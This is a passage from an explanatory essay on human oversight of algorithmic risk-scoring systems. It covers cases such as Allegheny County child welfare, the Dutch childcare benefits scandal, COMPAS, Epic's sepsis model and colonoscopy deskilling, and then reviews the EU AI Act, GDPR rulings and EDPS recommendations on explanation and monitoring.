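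The "correct" score is also only what the model would have calculated without the fault, so it could still be wrong about a child. Investigation results give some support to the workers' decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. But nobody investigated the calls that workers closed, so these figures cannot show how many children the workers missed.

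De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. A worker who saw "previous reports: 0" beside a file that listed three would know something was wrong and could tell someone able to fix it. But the researchers also suspect that a convenient summary might have discouraged workers from opening the file. Both effects seem plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how busy the workers are.

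### Flagged files in the Dutch benefits office

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials also reviewed a system's risk scores, with far worse results. The tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines one part of the scandal, a risk model that the authorities introduced in 2013. The model scored each application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and sent the highest-scoring applications to an official.

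Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office, points out that staff, never the model, decided who was entitled to a benefit. But according to Amnesty International, citing the Dutch data protection authority's investigation, the official received no information about why an application had a high score. The official could read the application, but did not know whether the score reflected a suspicious entry or the applicant's nationality.

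The review itself could be costly for families. Amnesty International says selection by the model led to an immediate suspension of payments. Dienst Toeslagen says it delayed payments on new applications but kept paying existing benefits at the old rate until the review was complete.

An explanation would have shown officials that some applicants had received points for not being Dutch. Some officials might have objected, but others could easily have taken foreign nationality as a good reason for suspicion, because the office used nationality openly in other work. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, it investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

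Strict rules and financial pressure caused much of the harm. Officials could reclaim all of a family's benefits over a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the family's own contribution. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection. A later comparison found no sign that officials treated applicants selected by the model more harshly than those selected in other ways. A better explanation of the model's scores would therefore not have prevented most of this harshness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officials lacked knowledge, and their employer also gave them the wrong aims.

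Explanations would probably have been more useful to the parents. When they asked what was wrong with their applications or which documents were missing, the authorities consistently refused to tell them. A parent who learned that a signature was missing could have supplied it. This fits Vredenburgh's argument that people need reasons to defend themselves, although the parents needed the official's reason for the decision rather than an explanation of the model's score.

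An outside investigation exposed the use of nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, opened it after receiving a tip in April 2017 that the office might be processing applicants' dual nationality. In July 2020 it reported that the model's use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. It reached this conclusion by establishing which data the office used and why, without needing explanations of individual scores. The office could have noticed a problem much earlier by comparing how often the model selected citizens and non-citizens. It had plenty of cases to compare, since about 583,000 households were receiving the benefit at the time of the report.

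Journalists at Lighthouse Reports tested a similar system directly in Rotterdam, after obtaining the city's model for scoring welfare recipients through public records requests and months of negotiations. Their experiment showed that the scoring systematically directed suspicion at vulnerable groups. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

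### Faults that outsiders found from outputs

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica tested the tool by checking whether the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, predicted who faced new charges within two years.

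COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, rating 47.7% of those who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants who did.

Northpointe replied that the scores meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct because they measured different things. The next table shows how this can happen with two invented groups of 1,000 people. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

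| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as such people in group B. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot make its flags equally reliable in both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both.

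COMPAS's outputs showed a real disparity but were not enough to determine whether the tool was unfair. People still have to decide which measure matters more and whether new charges are a fair record of reoffending, since police may arrest some people more readily than others. An explanation of one score would have helped even less, because COMPAS does not use race as an input and a faithful explanation might have listed only factors such as previous arrests and age.

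ProPublica also described a judge who rejected a plea deal after seeing that a Wisconsin defendant was rated as high risk, and sentenced him to two years in prison. At a later hearing, one of the designers of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, and the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months. The judge changed his mind because of information about the system's purpose, which is much like the general knowledge that Korteling and colleagues want people to have.

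The second fault concerns a model that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, the condition in Durán and Jongsma's example of the premature baby. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it despite little independent evidence of how well it worked. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

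Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At a warning threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It issued warnings in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model ranked a stay with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

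A doctor would soon have noticed that most warnings were false alarms, but would have had much more trouble noticing the missed cases, because nothing appears on the screen when a model fails to warn. Someone had to go through the records, find every patient who developed sepsis, and count how many had no warning. Epic reasonably objected that hospitals need to adjust the model before using it, but a hospital can only do this properly after measuring how the model performs on its own patients.

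The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was changing its sepsis model, partly to make it depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a warning based on that order adds little to what she knows. She could have recognised this problem from a single explanation that listed the order as a reason, but she could not have learned from it that the model missed two thirds of cases.

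### Whether people keep the skills they need

De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would correct its errors as well as those who had learned the job without it. Experienced staff may also lose their skills once a system does the work for them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, makes this argument about lawyers who review contracts drafted by AI, but offers no field evidence about them.

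The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its arrival and the three months after.

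The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards on days without AI. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

On the days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients. This was lower than the rate before AI was introduced, but about three points higher than the rate on days without AI in the same period. Looking only at the later period would therefore make AI appear to have improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become used to it.

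The study was observational, and the fall could have several other causes. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thinks tired or hurried doctors could account for the result. A heavier workload would also have affected the days with AI, and detection was somewhat lower on those days than before the AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

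Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of it may reflect an unusually good period followed by an ordinary one. In a published reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) and to other critics, the Polish researchers say they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to give definitive conclusions.

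*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A newer study from Norway did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (A polyp is any such growth, whether or not it is an adenoma.)

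| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they were using AI. After the researchers took it away, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. But the results do not rule out a moderate loss. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the study lasted long enough that ordinary learning could have hidden a decline in their skill.

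The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The studies also counted different things. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed smaller growths. The Norwegian study did not count some of these.

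Even a temporary loss of skill would matter for oversight, because people have to catch a system's errors while they are using it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails and detecting errors in its output. A doctor needs to be able to find growths herself for both, since the AI may be unavailable or may miss one.

An explanation might not preserve a doctor's skill at finding growths on her own. She can already check the AI's marks easily by looking at each marked spot for a growth, but this gives her no practice at finding growths the AI hasn't marked. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system. They mention explainable AI and cognitive forcing as possible remedies but tested neither.

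van de Sande and colleagues, who include Buijsman, recommend regular practice with the AI turned off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. They interpret the Polish results as "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The Polish study did not measure how doctors divided their attention, so this is no better established than a loss of skill. Their advice makes sense on either interpretation. If a lender already has officers decide a sample of applications before seeing the score, repeating this every year would also show whether their unaided judgement is getting worse.

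### How each problem came to light

The next table shows how people discovered each problem and whether an explanation of a single output could have revealed it. The last column is a judgement, because nobody tested explanations in any of these cases.

| Problem | How it came to light | Could one explanation have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs in Allegheny County | Not reported; workers corrected some decisions without identifying the fault | Possibly, if it displayed the inputs |
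| Nationality in the Dutch risk model | A tip, then a regulator's investigation of the data used | Yes, but officials might have accepted it |
| Unequal errors in COMPAS | Journalists compared scores with later charges | No |
| Missed sepsis cases | Researchers compared warnings with diagnoses | No, though it could have revealed the use of antibiotic orders |
| Lower detection in Polish colonoscopy | Researchers compared detection rates over time | No, because the change was in the doctors |

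The Dutch case most strongly supports the demand for explanations, because officials were reviewing people without knowing why those people had been flagged. The problems with COMPAS and the sepsis model support checking outputs, because each was a pattern across thousands of cases. The colonoscopy studies support checking doctors' performance too, because a hospital that monitors only its AI will not notice if its doctors are getting worse.

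Allegheny County is the only one of these cases where front-line staff demonstrably corrected a system's errors during ordinary work. They used the call and the original records, which they could consult without relying on the score. This is good evidence for human judgement, but that judgement depends on having independent information and time to use it. A reviewer who sees only a score and a summary generated from the same faulty inputs lacks both.

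Explanations may look less useful in these records than they are, because of how faults become public. Journalists and academics can often obtain a commercial system's scores and outcomes but can seldom inspect the system itself. A company that finds a fault by inspecting its model before release has little reason to announce it. The pneumonia model's dangerous rule about asthma is well known only because the researchers who found it published it.

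A county or a bank could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by showing a random half of its staff the main inputs beside the score and the other half only the score. It could then compare how often each group opened the original file, reported a fault, or overruled a score that later proved wrong.

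## What laws require and what experts recommend

Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a bank in the EU that uses AI to score loan applicants will have to both explain its decisions and monitor them. The Act also requires human oversight, testing and record-keeping. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. Robbins would make roughly the same distinction.

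### Four duties in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Four of its articles deal most directly with explanation and monitoring.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report risks |
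| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to a person it has harmed, if she asks |

In the text that the European Commission publishes, Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
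- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

Article 14's requirement of correct interpretation comes closest to a demand for explanations, and it mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what to consider. A provider might offer LIME coefficients, but a clear account of what a score means and how often it is wrong might also be enough. Understanding what the system can and cannot do is the general knowledge that Korteling and colleagues want people to have. Article 14 does not require the system to explain every output to the loan officer.

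Article 14 also treats oversight as one safeguard among several, meant to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider therefore cannot sell an inaccurate scoring system and rely on loan officers to correct its errors.

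*Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, notes that Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the financial sector's rules on internal governance.

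Article 72 requires the provider to keep checking that the system meets the Act's requirements, partly with data from deployers. A small bank may have too few applicants from one religious group to detect a gap in approval rates, but a provider that supplies twenty banks could combine their figures.

Neither article specifies which comparisons to make, and a bank may lack the group labels it needs for them. A 2026 amendment partly addresses the lack of labels by allowing providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. But the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the wider permission does not oblige them to look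 for bias.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This fits the view of Robbins and Buijsman that the decision needs explaining, not the algorithm. But the two are hard to separate if the loan officer simply followed the score, because the main elements of the decision are whatever produced the score.

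Article 86 of the EU AI Act is in the same chapter as the monitoring duties in Article 72. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, infers that lawmakers saw explanation as part of accountability after a system is in use, not as a design requirement.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

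The status of Articles 72 and 86 is less clear. The postponement does not mention their chapter, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 today. Providers also lack guidance on planning their monitoring under Article 72. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish that guidance.

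Many systems may remain exempt from the duties for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a bank could buy a scoring system in 2029 and still be exempt if the provider had first sold the same model in 2027. The reach of the exemption will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as the Dutch benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. According to Tech Policy Press, critics argue that the delay risks weakening the law at a critical moment.

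### Automated decisions under data protection law

Refused applicants already have some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

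The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could have an officer approve every score and argue that a person made the decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. BCG, a consultancy, warns companies that claiming human oversight is unlikely to succeed as a defence when staff routinely rely on a score. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than Article 22 because it also covers decisions in which a person played a real part.

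In February 2025, the Court decided what an explanation under Article 15 must contain. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

The Court required a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. Telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's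 interests against hers.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the system. A plausible explanation from a separate program would not meet this requirement if the credit agency's system had worked differently. The Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which the agency can produce and check directly against the system by changing the applicant's data and running the assessment again. However, the Court did not set out a test of faithfulness, and most applicants could not carry one out.

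The ruling also concerns only the decision about one person. An applicant may be told truthfully that a higher income would have got her the contract and still not know whether the agency requires the same income from everyone. To find that out, she would need Norvig's kind of check. The GDPR's introductory text calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures against discriminatory effects, so European data protection law does not rely on individual explanations alone either.

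South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, similarly combines explanation with other duties. According to Data Privacy Brasil, the law requires explanations of the reasoning behind decisions made by "high-impact" systems, in sectors such as health care and energy, but only as far as is technically feasible. It also requires risk management, protection for users and human supervision.

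### Four conditions for effective oversight

Laws can require oversight without ensuring that it works. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight: causal power (being able to change what happens), epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk).

The power an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who reviews AI recommendations on university applications may only need to be able to disregard them. The power must work in practice, so a broken stop button or a right to object that everyone ignores does not count. The overseer also needs enough knowledge to achieve her aims, but it does not have to be perfect.

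The next table pairs each condition with the closest duty in the AI Act and a case in which the condition was not met. The pairings are a matter of judgement, but the cases come from the EDPS paper on human oversight, published in September 2025.

| Condition | Closest duty in the AI Act | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override and stop the system; authority | Polish job centres let advisers change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some managers discouraged or forbade it |
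| Epistemic access | Understanding the system's limits; interpreting output; training | Basque judges and police reportedly often lacked the training to interpret scores for the risk of partner violence |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Fitting intentions | None stated | Australian officials approved automated welfare debts without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy |

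A better explanation would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden changes. Complying with the law is not enough either, since a bank could meet every duty in Article 14 and still pay its officers by the number of files they close.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, so blaming someone who does not meet them is hard to justify. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who is blamed anyway a "moral crumple zone", because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation as the front of a car protects its driver. The EDPS therefore wants organisations to investigate the whole arrangement after a failure, including the number of alerts and the procedures, before blaming the person at the controls.

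### The EDPS on explanations

The EDPS paper examines 12 common assumptions about human oversight, one of which is that transparency and explainable AI improve it. It considers this assumption sometimes misleading, for three reasons:

- Explanations usually clarify routine decisions, but oversight matters most in unusual cases, where the system may be out of its depth.
- An explanation can create false confidence, so that people stop questioning the system's assumptions and biases.
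- A coherent explanation can make a flawed system look legitimate.

As evidence, it cites a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation. This is a reason to be wary of simple explanations, though Haag's pooled results suggest that explanations make little difference on average.

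Later, the same paper recommends that systems' decisions should be explainable. It notes that staff who assess credit or job performance often have no natural baseline for judging a decision independently. For such high-stakes work, it says that models people can read directly have clear advantages. It describes methods such as LIME and SHAP as a useful but limited aid when a system is too complex to read directly.

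These positions are compatible if explanations are one source of information among several. The EDPS is less convincing when it suggests that LIME and SHAP clarify why a system made a particular decision, since either method can give the same explanation for two lenders with different rules.

### Other measures the EDPS recommends

Most of the EDPS's recommendations concern working conditions. Staff need enough time to review each case and must be able to overrule the system without fearing for their jobs. They also need training that includes examples of the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. This seems more promising than telling people that the bias exists, which is close to the minimum that Article 14 requires. The EDPS also cites the Joint Research Centre experiment on discriminatory advice as a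 sign that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight.

Some measures are meant to keep people alert. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted each one. A lender could similarly add invented applications with known errors to its officers' files. The officers would get feedback on whether their decisions were right, which they never get from real refusals, and the lender could measure how often they catch severe errors without waiting for one to occur. Officers might still learn to recognise the invented files, so success on these would not guarantee success on real ones.

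Another measure is the "four-eyes principle", under which two people review a critical decision. The second can review the first's decision, or both can judge independently. Independent judgement keeps the first opinion from influencing the second, but two people who see the same score may still make the same mistake. Article 14 requires a version of this principle for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

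The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of the overseers. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This rate does not measure how well the officers caught its mistakes. If VioGén were right 95% of the time, they might have rejected all of its wrong recommendations or only right ones. To find out, an auditor would have to check what happened in the cases where officers disagreed with the system.

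When there are too many decisions to review individually, the EDPS suggests reviewing a sample that includes more of the risky or low-confidence cases. It warns that sampling finds harm only after a decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may have no protection. Complaints and appeals can help protect these people, because an applicant may know about an error that nobody at the bank can see, such as a debt wrongly recorded as hers.

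For the organisation as a whole, the paper describes "institutionalised distrust", a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux. He assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken, and proposes rules to limit the damage they can do. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, have several people share decisions, and publish the results when they test their oversight. People who were harmed could go to court. Laux acknowledges that this would not make AI risk-free.

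Sterz and colleagues mention a technique that gives the overseer a narrower task. The system produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, people who chose from such lists were more accurate than people who could choose any answer. However, the probability is an average over many cases and may not hold if new cases differ from those used to calibrate the system.

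These measures cannot make an unlawful or scientifically unsound system acceptable. The EDPS, for example, would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright rather than ask recruiters to correct it. It also wants standard measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors. Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on the subject, goes further. According to Sterz and colleagues, he thinks organisations should have evidence that people can oversee a system before the law makes them rely on that oversight.

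### A panel of 30 experts

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked 30 experts whether they agreed that "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." According to the article that Data Privacy Brasil republished, 77% of them, about 23 people, disagreed or strongly disagreed.

Most of those who disagreed argued that oversight depends on explanations or that the two serve different purposes. Linda Leopold of H&M Group said that effective oversight relies on explainability, and Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said that without it a person merely rubber-stamps decisions. Another panellist, Chow, argued that more oversight may increase the need for explanations, because without them people would have a dangerous illusion of control. Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology company e& stressed that explanations help people challenge decisions about themselves,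 which resembles Vredenburgh's argument for informed self-advocacy.

Others pointed out the limits of explanations. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that AI reasoning has become as complex as the human brain. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki said that many modern systems are too complex for anyone to describe their behaviour clearly. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thought that oversight is much harder without understanding the system, but that strong oversight and expertise are critical where explanations are impossible. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank asked what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose.

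The wording of the statement makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who believes oversight cannot be effective without explanations will reject it almost by definition. Someone who thinks explanations exist to help applicants will also reject it, even if she believes officers can catch errors without them. Walsh's objection doesn't clearly support either answer, since people may need explanations even if they cannot have them.

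A panel of selected experts shows what those experts think, but it does not test whether oversight works. For example, Gupta's claim is too strong as a general rule, because hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected wrong scores without being given any explanation of them. His claim is more plausible for a reviewer who, unlike those workers, has no other information about the case.

One of the article's recommendations, which an organisation could follow fairly easily, is to compare how often people reject a system's outputs in practice with how often they did so in testing. A lender could also compare the rejection rate with the system's error rate. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and its loan officers reject only 1% of its outputs, they are catching at most a tenth of its errors, however good its explanations are.
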